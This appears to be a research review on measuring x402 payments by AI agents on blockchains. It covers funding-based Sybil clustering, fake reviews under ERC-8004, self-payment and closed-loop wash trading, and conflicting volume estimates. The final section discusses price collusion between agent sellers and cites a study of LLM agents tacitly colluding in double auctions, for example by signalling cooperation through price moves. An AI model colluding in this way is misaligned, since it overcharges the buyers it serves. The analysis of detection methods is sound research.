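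The Arbitrum Foundation also used the last ether transfer out of each account, which can reveal where an operator collected leftover ether. According to its code repository, *sybil detection*, the foundation linked accounts by these first and last transfers, split the largest groups with a community-detection algorithm, and looked for known patterns such as a common funding source or similar activity. One cluster contained 121 addresses that would each have qualified for tokens. The foundation treated each cluster as a single recipient.

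x402 calls for a small change to the method. The facilitator pays the network fee, so an address that only makes x402 purchases never needs ether and may have no first ether transfer to trace. Ling and colleagues therefore followed the USDC that filled each buyer's wallet.

### Exchanges and contracts

Step 4 matters because exchanges send ether withdrawals from a hot wallet, an address that the exchange uses for many customers. If X had stayed in the tree, all five buyers would have formed one group, together with every stranger whose first ether came from X. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) warns that hot wallets produce a perfect star of transfers, and that a detector may mistake ordinary users for Sybils if they also use the same few applications. Comparing more kinds of activity makes such coincidences rarer.

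Contracts cause the same problem. For example, the contract of a bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, may be the first funder of everyone who arrives that way. Arbitrum's analysts removed bridges, exchanges and other contracts before drawing any links. Ling and colleagues also require the funder to be "bespoke", meaning that nearly all its recipients belong to a single group made up of buyers and the seller they pay.

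These exclusions help people who want to avoid detection. An operator who withdraws money from an exchange to each new address separately never creates an F. Ling and colleagues found three wallets that paid almost nobody but themselves. Their first money came from the exchanges Binance and Gate, so the funding rule did not link them. All three stopped within the same two seconds, which would be unlikely if they had independent owners.

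An operator can also send one deposit to a contract that splits it among a hundred addresses, so *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) keeps such transfers in its data. Analysts can often identify the address that called the contract, as Xiong and colleagues did for 155 of 157 reviewers whose first funder was a contract.

Where an address sends money can be better evidence of who controls it than where its money came from. Exchanges create a separate deposit address for each customer, so two addresses that send money to the same deposit address probably belong to the same person. *Tutela* (2022), a tool for checking how private an Ethereum user's activity is, identifies a deposit address by checking whether it forwards what it receives to the exchange soon afterwards, in nearly the same amount. The inference about ownership fails if the customer is a shop that has given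 its deposit address to buyers.

Few studies have checked address clusters against ground truth. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the labels of Chainalysis, the largest blockchain-tracing firm, with records from three illicit services that police had seized. Accuracy ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, while fewer than 0.5% of the labels were false positives. The firm's clusters were often incomplete but rarely included addresses that belonged to someone else. This is encouraging for careful clustering in general, but the three services were a mixer and two drug markets, and nobody has comparable records for AI agents.

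Airdrops provide weaker labels. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* used 193,701 addresses from a Binance airdrop, 23,240 of them confirmed Sybils. An address counted as confirmed if manual analysis and clustering had raised a suspicion and its owner either didn't appeal or lost the appeal, so an honest owner who never noticed the accusation would count as a Sybil. Trusta, a clustering method, had an F1 of about 81% against these labels, but clustering had helped to produce them, so the score partly measures how well two clustering methods agree.

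### One treasury, many agents

Suppose that address T sends $50 in USDC to each of 300 new addresses one morning, and that all 300 then buy from a service at address H.

T might be the treasury of a custodial wallet company. Three hundred customers have each paid it $50 by card, and it has topped up their agents from its own USDC. H sells something they all want. Or the owner of H might also own T and the 300 addresses, and be using them to make H look popular. The first-funder rule produces the same tree in both cases, with T at the top and 300 branches.

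The details that look suspicious all have ordinary explanations. The amounts are equal because the customers bought the same starter plan, and the addresses appeared together because the company opened them in a batch. The payments are frequent and regular because software makes them, and identical because H charges a fixed price per request. Ling and colleagues conclude that most of the established signs of fake trading, including shared funding, lose their value as evidence among AI agents. They describe custodial services for agents as normally funding addresses from a treasury.

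Ling and colleagues cite lnpay, which runs a payment gateway, as an example of that design. lnpay is also the largest linked cluster in their data. One funder supplied 337 wallets with exactly $50 or $40 each, and those wallets paid lnpay's address 31.6 million times without buying from any outside seller. The gateway's product page carries the name AIsa, and Circle, which issues USDC, lists AIsa in its partner directory as a provider of micropayments for AI agents. Ling and colleagues do not claim that one party controls the cluster, and they leave open whether real customers are behind its payments.

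The bespoke-funder rule should avoid flagging most custodians. Customers of an ordinary wallet company buy from many sellers, so their payments don't all lead to one address. This protection fails if the company also runs the gateway its customers buy through. Each agent then pays the gateway, and the company pays the actual sellers separately, perhaps by bank transfer. The gateway could even return the USDC to the treasury to fund the next top-ups, while the customers' real money moved by card. On the ledger, such a company would be very hard to distinguish from a seller that buys from itself.

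### Telling a custodian from a false crowd

Several further facts would help.

| Fact | Custodial company | False crowd | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the funded addresses pay | Many unrelated sellers | One seller, or a few with the same owner | Ledger |
| Where the seller's takings go | To the seller's own owners and suppliers | Back to the treasury | Ledger |
| When the addresses start and stop | As customers join and leave | Together | Ledger |
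| How activity varies over the day | With the customers' waking hours | Hardly at all | Ledger |
| Who pays for the top-ups | The customers | The operator | Card and bank records |
| Whether anyone received a service | Customers can confirm it | Nobody can | The companies' records |

The strongest ledger test is where the seller's revenue goes. No step of an x402 purchase sends revenue back to whoever funded the buyer, so a seller that regularly sends revenue there has some other connection to the funder. The seller may still be the gateway just described.

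Timing is weaker evidence. In the second-largest cluster that Ling and colleagues found, 70.33% of the paying addresses made their first purchase on the same day. Independent customers would rarely do that, but a wallet company that moved its existing customers to x402 in a single day would produce the same pattern.

Ling and colleagues measured daily rhythm with a score that is 0 when a payer is equally active at every hour and rises as activity concentrates in one part of the day. Among the more active payers, the median was 0.79 for customers of services in a public x402 catalogue and 0.12 for payers in the linked clusters. This suggests that people probably trigger much of the catalogue traffic, even if software makes the payments. But 7.4% of the payers in the clusters scored above 1.5, which indicates a very strong daily rhythm, so some of the clusters may serve real people as well.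 An honest agent that watches prices all night would also show no daily rhythm.

Analysts can also demand more evidence before they merge addresses. The blog post *Funding Is Not Identity* (2026) proposes giving two addresses that share one funder only the label "related candidate". To merge them, its rule requires at least two shared funders and at least two cases in which the addresses were funded within 5,000 blocks of each other. It also ignores any funder with more than 50 recipients, on the assumption that such a funder is a service. The rule would therefore skip both the honest wallet company with 300 customers and a false crowd of 300. It would also skip lnpay's 337 wallets, whether they belong to separate customers or form a false crowd.

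The evidence in the last two rows of the table could establish who the principal is, but it is not on the ledger. A list of 300 customers with 300 separate card payments would be hard to fake. Without such records, an analyst can say that the addresses share a source of money and perhaps a key holder, but has to guess who the principal is.

### The ERC-8004 study

Xiong and colleagues ran the largest test of the first-funder rule among AI agents in their study of ERC-8004, published in June 2026 and revised in October. They collected the registrations and reviews up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, another Ethereum-type blockchain. The three chains had 173,473 registered agents in total.

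| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Addresses that posted reviews | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged through shared first funders | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row is the study's estimate of how many registrations correspond to a working agent. The study's abstract describes the services as live endpoints, but the count in the body covers services declared in registration files, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. Most registrations are placeholders, and 49,187 of them use the same stock description of a trading agent, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

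Even the number of registrations is uncertain. Using a public registry interface in August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 across 26 blockchains, but they found fewer on Ethereum and Base than Xiong and colleagues had found there in May.

Agents registered in a large batch may have different operators. An account belonging to Nookplot, a platform for agents, received 6,975 of the tokens that represent registered agents and sent 6,909 of them to different addresses. Nookplot had registered agents for other people.

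To find false reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first ether (or the equivalent currency on BNB Smart Chain) back through as many funders as they could, and grouped reviewers who shared the earliest funder they found. They also joined groups across chains, so if an address was the first funder of one reviewer on Base and another on Ethereum, both reviewers went into the same group. They left out funders that were contracts.

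The paper doesn't mention leaving out exchanges. An exchange's hot wallet is usually an ordinary address with a key, not a contract, so a rule that removes only contracts would keep it. Two strangers who each bought their first ether on the same exchange would then share a root, and the rule would flag both. Tracing back through several funders makes this more likely, as does joining the chains. A wallet company's treasury would also connect all its customers. The 90.6% on Base could therefore include many honest reviewers, and nobody knows how many. The abstract says reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but shared funding supports no more than the method section's more cautious term for a group, "candidate coordinated campaign".

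The reviewers' behaviour makes a stronger case in some of the groups. Xiong and colleagues measured how often a group repeats itself:

repeat share = 1 − (number of different reviewer–agent pairs) / (number of reviews)

On Ethereum, one group of nine reviewers posted 90 reviews of three agents. Its repeat share was 0.70, meaning that the reviews covered 27 different reviewer-agent pairs. That is every possible pair, so each reviewer rated all three agents, on average more than three times each. Nearly nine in ten of the scores were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, a group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of the chain's total. They gave a score of 70 in 73.2% of their reviews.

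In the clearest case, on Base, one address used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. 56 of them had the same whole history of eight transactions followed by ten reviews in a row. Independent customers are unlikely to behave this way. But because the wallets' first funder was a contract, the rule behind the headline percentages would have missed the link between them. Finding it required the extra step of tracing the contract's caller.

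Reviewers' payment histories provide another check, which doesn't depend on funding. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever sent a USDC payment of the type that x402 uses. The other 93.8% could not have bought anything from the agents they rated through x402 in USDC, unless they paid from a different address than the one that posted the review. Many of their reviews may be worthless even if they were all written by different people.

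### Is the payer an AI agent?

An analyst who has grouped the addresses correctly and knows that Dana is the principal behind one of them still doesn't know whether an AI agent makes Dana's payments. A script follows fixed instructions, such as "buy a forecast at six every morning", while an agent uses a model to decide whether to buy one. Both sign the same kind of authorisation, and the facilitator posts it the same way.

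Whether an AI agent or a script controls an address hardly matters for identifying self-dealing, since the customer is fake either way. But the distinction is very important for estimating the size of the agent economy, or for working out whether the sellers in a market are systems that can learn from one another's prices.

Researchers have long studied trading bots by their behaviour. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) describes addresses on Solana, a blockchain designed differently from Ethereum, by how often they transact, how many transactions they send, what share succeed, what fees they pay and how many different tokens they handle. These measures can help characterise automated trading, but the study acknowledges that they reveal a bot's purpose only indirectly. They are even less useful for telling an AI model from a simpler program that trades just as fast.

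Hodge (2026), writing for TRM Labs in *Who's Actually Paying?*, attempted an estimate for x402 and arrived at a low one. TRM sells blockchain-monitoring tools, and the article ends by calling for compliance systems suited to agents, so TRM has a commercial interest in the subject. That interest doesn't obviously favour a low estimate.

Hodge began with all payments that known x402 facilitators had settled on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements. Three screens removed payments that were unlikely to be commerce:

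1. payments from an address to itself;
2. bulk flows from only one or two payers;
3. payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers.

That left $25.62 million, a little under half. The screens count addresses, not owners, so a seller that paid itself from a dozen wallets could pass all three, while an honest new seller with nine customers would be excluded.

Hodge then applied two tests of agency to what remained. A payer passed the permissive test if a facilitator had posted its payments, the payments averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. To pass the strict test, a payer also had to keep this up for months and have either registered under ERC-8004 or paid more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the screened commerce (about $1.9 million) by the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) by the strict one.

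Both figures depend heavily on the condition that payment amounts vary. Hodge assumes that a real agent explores different services and so pays different prices, while an address that always pays the same price is probably a script repeatedly calling one service. Hodge acknowledges that this may undercount agents, because many could have a single purpose. Dana's single-purpose agent, for example, uses an AI model to decide when a forecast is worth buying, but it fails even the permissive test because it pays $0.001 every time.

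The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A script might send every new customer review on a website to a translation service that charges by the word. It makes no decisions, but its payments vary with the length of the reviews. If it runs for several months and uses a second translation service for Japanese, it also passes the strict test. A person who buys articles at different prices through an app could pass it too.

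So the true share could be above 7.5% or below 0.6%. Hodge's range shows how much the answer changes with the definition, but it doesn't set limits on the number of agents. Registration under ERC-8004 adds little to the strict test, since anyone can register a script and most registered agents have no valid file that lists a service.

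## Economic substance: whether the money reaches anyone outside

An analyst who can't tell whether an AI agent or a script made a payment can still follow the money. A payment has economic substance if it moves value between parties with separate interests. Payments between wallets with the same owner have none, however many there are. A cluster of linked addresses has value closure if money paid inside it never reaches anyone outside. If a closed cluster has a single owner, the payments inside it have no economic substance.

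### Wash trading

In wash trading, the same party is both buyer and seller. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, defines it in its *Futures Glossary* as making transactions that look like purchases and sales "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". Suppose someone owns 1,000 units of an obscure token and sells them back and forth between two of her own accounts at $5 each. After a hundred trades, the exchange reports $500,000 of trading. She still has her tokens and has lost only the fees, but other investors may take the volume as a sign of interest in the token.

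In *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, Victor and Weintraud (2021) searched for wash trades on IDEX and EtherDelta, two exchanges that settled trades on Ethereum. For each token, they drew a graph with an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade. They looked for sets of accounts in which a path of arrows led from each account to every other. They kept only the sets that had appeared at least 100 times, because honest traders sometimes form such sets by chance.

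Within each set, their program checked whether every trader ended with about as many tokens as they started with. Suppose P sells 100 tokens to Q, Q sells 100 to R, R sells 99.5 back to P, and P then sells 40 to Q. Over all four trades, P is down 40.5 tokens, so the program drops the last trade and checks the first three. Over those, P is down 0.5, R is up 0.5 and Q is unchanged. These differences are within the program's limit of 1% of the average trade, here about one token, so it labels the three trades as wash trades.

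Victor and Weintraud found $159 million of wash trading between 2017 and 2020, which they consider a lower bound because their thresholds were strict. Wash trading affected more than 30% of the tokens on each exchange. In most of the wash trades on EtherDelta, an account traded with itself, which the exchange could easily have blocked.

For a token trade, the ledger records both the token moving to the buyer and the ether moving to the seller. An x402 settlement records only the payment, so an analyst can see a loop only after adding the ordinary transfers that return the money.

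Sellers on x402 have reasons to fake sales. Ling and colleagues note that public indexes rank services by their number of completed payments, and that some projects have issued tokens whose appeal depends on that number. Faking sales also costs very little. They estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for all 136.7 million settlements in their census, or a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, was only $143,000.

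### Six signs of fake activity, and an honest agent

Ling and colleagues sort the established signs of fake activity into six criteria and argue that honest agents would trigger most of them. Suppose a port uses an AI agent to decide when its cranes must stop for high winds. The agent pays a weather service a fixed $0.001 for a reading every minute around the clock, or $1.44 a day. A wallet company holds the agent's key and funds the agent from the same treasury it uses for several hundred other customers' agents.

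| Criterion | What an investigator looks for | The port's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing | Payer and payee have the same owner, or the payers have a common funder | Suspicious: it has the same funder as hundreds of other agents |
| Closed loops | Money circulates and every balance ends where it began | Not suspicious: the agent is $1.44 poorer each day |
| Lack of substance | The same money goes around again, with no new money and no net transfer | Not suspicious: the weather service keeps the $1.44 |
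| Odd amounts | Identical sums, round numbers or unnatural digits | Suspicious: every payment is $0.001 |
| Machine timing | Accounts start together or pay at regular intervals | Suspicious: it pays every 60 seconds |
| Exclusivity | An account deals with only one venue or a few partners | Suspicious: it buys from one seller |

Unusual amounts worked reasonably well as a sign of wash trading on exchanges where people trade. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) applied Benford's law, which says that in many sets of numbers about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. By that test, an average of 16.3% of the volume on unregulated exchanges was fabricated, while regulated exchanges deviated little from the expected pattern. All of the port's payments begin with a 1, but that is because the seller set the price. Checking amounts can also miss fraud. Victor and Weintraud found natural-looking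 trade sizes on both exchanges they studied, with fewer large trades than small ones and peaks at round numbers, despite the $159 million of wash trading.

Ling and colleagues think timing is still somewhat useful as evidence. Demand usually makes an agent's payments somewhat irregular, while a script that serves no demand can pay at perfectly even intervals for weeks. But they accept that an honest agent on a schedule can pay just as evenly, as the port's agent does.

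Ling and colleagues make value closure their main test because the two criteria that the port's agent passes both depend on where the money goes.

The test is only as accurate as the clusters it uses. If an analyst wrongly put the baker, the miller and the mechanic from the earlier cycle example in one cluster, they would find perfect value closure, even though all the payments were ordinary purchases.

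### The x402 census

In their census, published in July 2026, Ling and colleagues counted 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million on Base over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They accepted only signed authorisations submitted by a known facilitator, which makes the count depend on the list of facilitators. Nobody keeps an official list, so they combined one from Allium, a data firm, with one from x402scan, a public index. The two lists agreed on 29 of 30 facilitators, and the thirtieth had posted only 0.01% of the payments.

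Requiring an authorisation also excluded ordinary transfers, which many of the addresses that submit authorisations send too. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted an authorisation would have given a total of $42.3 billion.

Ramji and colleagues use a somewhat wider rule. They also accept an authorisation if the payee is a known x402 seller, which captures payments to sellers whose facilitator is missing from the lists. They include payments through two contracts built for x402 as well.

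To find out where the money went, Ling and colleagues added the transfers that fund buyers and empty sellers' wallets to the graph. They used the bespoke-funder rule to group sellers with their buyers, and linked addresses ending in the same characters when the match was too unlikely to be chance. Then they sorted every settlement into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Rule | Share of settlements | Value | Share of value |
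|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Payer and payee are the same address, or no money leaves their cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The analysis found no cluster containing both payer and payee | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious settlements come from one episode in November 2025, when the three wallets that later stopped within the same two seconds paid themselves 27.1 million times. Self-payment doesn't use up money, so one dollar can generate unlimited volume. Self-payments make up a fifth of all settlements in the census and, by subtraction, about half of the value.

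The rest of the fictitious tier consists of four closed clusters. In each, a funder sent money to a group of buyers, the buyers paid one seller, and the seller returned all of it to the cluster. The four sellers handled $779,489 in total, and the largest returned $422,064 to its cluster's funder.

Ling and colleagues call this the only tier that is certainly manufactured. That is hard to dispute for the self-payments but less certain for the four clusters, because an honest gateway whose customers pay by card could also produce a perfectly closed loop. This doubt applies to only about 1% of the settlements.

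### How $10,000 can become $415,765

lnpay, the gateway with 337 identically funded wallets, accounts for 23% of all settlements in the census. Ling and colleagues traced its money as follows.

| Flow | Amount |
|---|---|
| USDC that the funder put in | $10,000 |
| Payments from the 337 wallets to lnpay's address | $415,765 |
| Transfers from lnpay's address back to the funder | $408,848 |
| Remainder | $6,917 |

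The payments averaged 1.3 cents, and 98.34% of the money returned to the funder. The wallets also received $1,261,430 in x402 payments, of which only $314 came from outside the group.

A little algebra shows how a small sum can support so much volume. Suppose a funder starts with *K* dollars, and after each round of payments gets back a share *r* of the money and spends it again. The total that the seller receives approaches

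*K* + *Kr* + *Kr*² + … = *K* / (1 − *r*)

With *K* = $10,000 and *r* = 0.9834, the limit is about $602,000, so the cluster could have reached $415,765 without more outside money. If nothing leaked out, *r* would be 1 and there would be no limit. Dollar volume is only slightly harder to inflate than the number of payments.

lnpay's payments count as internal, not fictitious, because some of the remaining $6,917 left the cluster. Ling and colleagues move a cluster to the internal tier if even one cent leaves it.

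An honest custodial company could produce internal settlements, so they don't prove fraud, and Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intentions or about business conducted off the ledger. They compare these payments to entries in the internal books of Stripe, a payment processor, which may reflect real sales but wouldn't each be counted as a new merchant adopting Stripe. They are less careful in their summary, where they describe 84.98% of settlements, the first two tiers together, as operators paying among their own addresses, although their definition of the internal tier doesn't require a common owner.

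Two other large clusters follow a similar pattern. One includes a service called t54, and only 272,779 of the cluster's 29.5 million settlements went to anyone outside it. Ling and colleagues divide a cluster's total settlements by the number that end outside it to get its inflation factor, which is about 108 here. In the other cluster, ainalyst, four wallets made nearly 8.9 million payments, and the factor is 7,801. ainalyst's seller got its money back 16 seconds after funding a buyer.

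Shared funding is weak evidence by itself, but the three largest clusters each have at least one further sign, such as lnpay's returns to its funder or ainalyst's rapid repayment. These three contain 80% of the internal settlements. If every cluster without a second sign were independent, the first two tiers would still contain 72.38% of settlements.

### Stars and clocks

Ling and colleagues also examined the settlements without the funding and return transfers. They used label propagation, in which each address repeatedly adopts the group label most common among the addresses it trades with, giving more weight to frequent partners. The resulting groups were stars, each with one seller in the centre and many buyers who paid almost nobody else. The 20 largest stars contained 93% of the settlements.

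Sellers rarely had customers in common or spent income on other sellers' services, though one would expect both in a market where agents buy from one another. Among the 40 largest sellers, the median pair shared no buyers. Payments rarely ran in both directions between two addresses, and a fifth of the settlements went to addresses that never made an x402 payment themselves.

A star is nonetheless a normal shape. A water company and its customers form one, and Ling and colleagues warn that an honest service that bills by use would too. lnpay also looks like an ordinary star until the analyst includes the transfers that return money to the funder. The star shows that x402 isn't yet a marketplace in which agents trade widely with one another, but it doesn't show whether the buyers are real.

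Daily rhythm separates the groups better. The median score in the fictitious tier was only 0.08, slightly below that of the internal clusters and far below that of the customers of advertised services. A randomly chosen customer of an advertised service has a stronger rhythm than a randomly chosen active payer from the fictitious tier 85% of the time, and a stronger rhythm than one from an internal cluster 78% of the time. But the port's agent would score 0, below the fictitious tier's median.

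Wallets used once and abandoned are much rarer in the fictitious and internal tiers than across the whole network, which contradicts the popular rule of thumb that such wallets belong to bots. About 2% of payers in those tiers were active on only one day, compared with 72.64% of all payers. Operators apparently set up their wallets and keep using them, while many people try x402 once and leave. Among payers who lasted more than a week, 94% of those in the fictitious tier also lasted more than four weeks, compared with 59% of the customers of advertised services. An agent that buys wind readings for years would again resemble the payers in the fictitious tier.

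Changes in the daily total are more revealing than individual payers' habits. On 13 November 2025, the number of settlements rose by almost two million as the self-paying wallets started, and on 28 November it fell by 1.8 million as they stopped. On 1 January 2026, Coinbase, whose facilitator posts most of the payments, began charging a fee per settlement, and the daily total fell by 684,000. Ling and colleagues can't fully separate the fee's effect from the effect of several clusters winding down in the same weeks. A new version of x402, announced in December, had no visible effect.

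Meanwhile, the number of active payers fell from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January, while the average payer went from 23 settlements a month to 832. Growing adoption would normally increase the number of payers. Even October's count was high in large part because of the launch of PING, a token that people obtained by making x402 payments, so many of those payers probably wanted the token and not a service.

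### The unattributed tail

The remaining 20.5 million settlements came from 457,400 payers whom the funding rules could not link to the sellers they paid. Some may be independent customers, while others may belong to the sellers and have received their money through an exchange. Ling and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how many of these payers behave like those in fake activity.

They first sampled 500 payers from across the range of activity. Seven people read a summary of each payer's behaviour and labelled the payer organic, non-organic or ambiguous. The majority chose non-organic for 280 payers and organic for 158, and the researchers set the other 62 aside. Agreement among the seven was moderate to good, at 0.651 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

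Ling and colleagues then trained three kinds of models on nine features, including the number and value of a payer's settlements, the number of sellers it paid and the number of days it was active. They left out funding so that the models wouldn't just rediscover the clusters. The best model had a precision of 88.7% and a recall of 84.3% for the non-organic label. A majority vote of the three models flagged 87.82% of the payers in the unattributed tail.

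That figure is much weaker evidence than it appears, as Ling and colleagues warn. The precision measures how often a model agreed with seven annotators, not how often a payer was actually fake. The annotators may have labelled anything that looked automated as non-organic. All three models would then have learned the same bias and would agree with one another because of it. The port's agent, with its thousands of tiny payments to one seller, would probably be labelled non-organic. The figure also counts payers, not dollars, so it doesn't show how much of the tail's $12.8 million is real commerce. Ling and colleagues keep the estimate out of their main results.

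### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Without a reliable classifier, Ling and colleagues can only set bounds on the value of independent commerce. Removing the fictitious tier leaves $20,258,746, or 45.92% of the value, and removing the internal tier as well leaves $12,835,402.

The lower figure comes from Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services. The catalogue's 25,163 offers on Base shared only 811 payment addresses, of which 624 had ever received an x402 payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Advertised services received about $13.3 million, but almost all came from self-payments or from inside a cluster. Only $187,861 came from payers with no known link to the seller.

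The upper figure is more than a hundred times the lower one, and neither is a firm limit. The lower figure may leave out real customers' payments to private services that don't advertise in the catalogue, but some of the $187,861 may also come from sellers who funded their buyers in ways the analysis didn't detect. The upper figure would rise if any of the four closed clusters had real customers, or if facilitators missing from the lists handled a lot of honest trade.

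Better tracing could narrow the range, but the ledger still wouldn't show which sellers delivered anything. It doesn't record whether lnpay, or a seller with a thousand independent buyers, answered the requests it was paid for.

### How the counting rule changes the total

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, and describes the field as rapidly maturing. The total is close to that of Ling and colleagues, but the conclusion is almost the opposite. The article cites faster spending and repeat funding as signs that developers are making automated commerce part of their everyday work, but a cluster that recycles its own money would also produce both.

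Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports the largest recent total, 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion in August 2026. Bitquery, a blockchain-data firm, counted every successful signed USDC authorisation on five Ethereum-type chains, whether or not it involved a known facilitator.

However, 88% of that value went through one contract on Arbitrum, a bridge that moves USDC between blockchains. Its users sign the same kind of authorisation as x402 buyers, but their median payment was $749, and one user moved $10 million. Without the bridge, the August total falls to $317 million. Much of what remains isn't x402 commerce either. On Polygon, for example, most of the value went to a trading venue.

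Payments of about a cent or less, which Bitquery classifies as agent payments, made up 71% of the count and almost none of the value. Bitquery puts their value at about $57,000 across Base and Polygon, but its figures for individual addresses imply more. One group of wallets on Polygon made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent, which alone total $57,000. The corrected total would still be tiny compared with $2.59 billion.

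Bitquery counted $35.9 million in payments on Base alone in August. Jin and colleagues, who counted only payments involving a known facilitator or its settlement contract, found more payments but a total of only $639,049 in the 30 days to early August. Part of the gap comes from a checkout system for ordinary merchants, which Bitquery included and which collected about $7 million in August. The system holds money in escrow and recorded only 70 refunds in 168,413 completed payments. This could mean that buyers are satisfied with what they receive, as Bitquery infers, but a seller buying from itself wouldn't ask for a refund either.

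Other analysts start from a narrower count and then remove suspected fakes. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, produced with the data firm Artemis, puts x402 payments at $15.0 million from the launch in May 2025 to April 2026, excluding wash trades and tests. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three totals for one 30-day period. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, using data from x402's own website. Allium's data showed about $3 million, and a filter from Artemis reduced the total to $1.6 million.

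| Source | What it counts | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | All signed USDC authorisations on five chains | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
| Bitquery | The same, without the bridge | August 2026 | About 18 million | $317 million |
| Bitquery | All signed USDC authorisations on Base | August 2026 | 9.7 million | $35.9 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Payments on Base through known facilitators | 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 |
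| Ling and colleagues | Payments on Base through known facilitators | 280 days to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | The same, unattributed tier only | 280 days to June 2026 | 20.5 million | $12.8 million |
| Visa | x402 payments, without identified wash trades and tests | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

The filters remove different amounts. Hodge discarded about half of the value. According to the research firm Four Pillars, Artemis's filter flagged an average of 63.94% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90.21% on one day. Artemis doesn't publish its rules because projects could use them to avoid detection. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the filter also removes honest agents. The rules of Ling and colleagues are public, so outsiders can check them, but sellers can read them too.

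The rule for choosing which payments to count can reverse the description of a market. Ling and colleagues found Solana more concentrated than Base, with one seller receiving 64.52% of the settlements through known facilitators. Bitquery called Solana the one chain that behaves like a market, because no seller received more than 5.4% of the payments on a sampled day in August. Solana has no authorisation event, so Bitquery counted every payment of a cent or less if someone other than the payer had covered the network fee. This rule captures many payments through unlisted facilitators, but also spam. The two studies also cover different periods, and x402 may have changed on Solana between them.

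Even a careful rule can leave the largest buyer unclassified. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, or about three times a second. The payments came in 183,820 different amounts, which suggests a service that charges by use, and they averaged about 0.7 cents, for a total of roughly $92,000. The receiving address had made only six payments of its own. The money had neither returned to the buyer nor reached anyone else, so the ledger did not yet show whether the two addresses had the same owner.

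## Collusion: agreements that payments may not show

Even if an analyst knows that two sellers are independent firms with real customers, the sellers may still be colluding to overcharge those customers.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because collusion also requires a threat of punishment that makes cheating on the arrangement unprofitable for competitors. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) calls this requirement enforcement.

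### Why a cartel needs a threat

Suppose Nimbus and Stratus, two independent firms, sell identical weather forecasts to AI agents. Each forecast costs $0.002 to produce. A thousand agents each buy one forecast a day from whichever firm is cheaper, and split evenly when the prices are equal. If both firms charge $0.005, each sells 500 forecasts and makes a profit of $1.50 a day.

One day Stratus cuts its price to $0.004. It sells all 1,000 forecasts and earns $2.00, $0.50 more than before. It keeps earning the extra $0.50 a day as long as Nimbus charges $0.005. If Nimbus matches the cut, each firm earns $1.00 a day, and Stratus makes $0.50 a day less than it did before the cut for as long as the lower price lasts.

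In general, a cut that brings a one-day gain *g* doesn't pay if the rival's response costs the cheater *c* a day for *n* days and

*n* × *c* > *g*

Here one day of matched prices cancels the gain, and a second day turns it into a loss. If Stratus expects a price cut to be matched, it will keep its price at $0.005, and buyers will go on paying $3 a day more than the forecasts cost to produce. Without that threat, the two firms would undercut each other until the price was just above $0.002.

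### Forms of cooperation and the payments they leave

In an explicit agreement, competitors tell each other what they will do. In tacit collusion, they reach the same result without discussing it, because each has learned that the other will retaliate against a price cut. They may still signal to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) gives the example of a seller that lowers its asking price by one cent in a quiet market to show that it wants to cooperate.

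Parallel pricing means that prices stay equal or move together with no threat behind them, for instance because both firms buy from the same supplier. If Nimbus and Stratus had the same owner, their equal prices would be teamwork under one principal rather than collusion, which requires separate principals. The owner might still be misleading buyers about how much choice they have.

| Arrangement | Payments that might reveal it | An innocent source of the same payments |
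|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree that one will hold back, and compensate it | An edge from one competitor to the other | One firm buys data from the other |
| Rivals agree to take turns winning a buyer's contracts | The buyer's payments alternate between them | The buyer wants to keep two suppliers in business |
| Rivals agree to divide the customers | The sellers have no buyers in common | The sellers offer different things |
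| Tacit collusion on price | None needed | – |
| Parallel pricing | None needed | – |
| Teamwork under one principal | Shared funding, or revenue that ends in one place | A wallet company serves both sellers |

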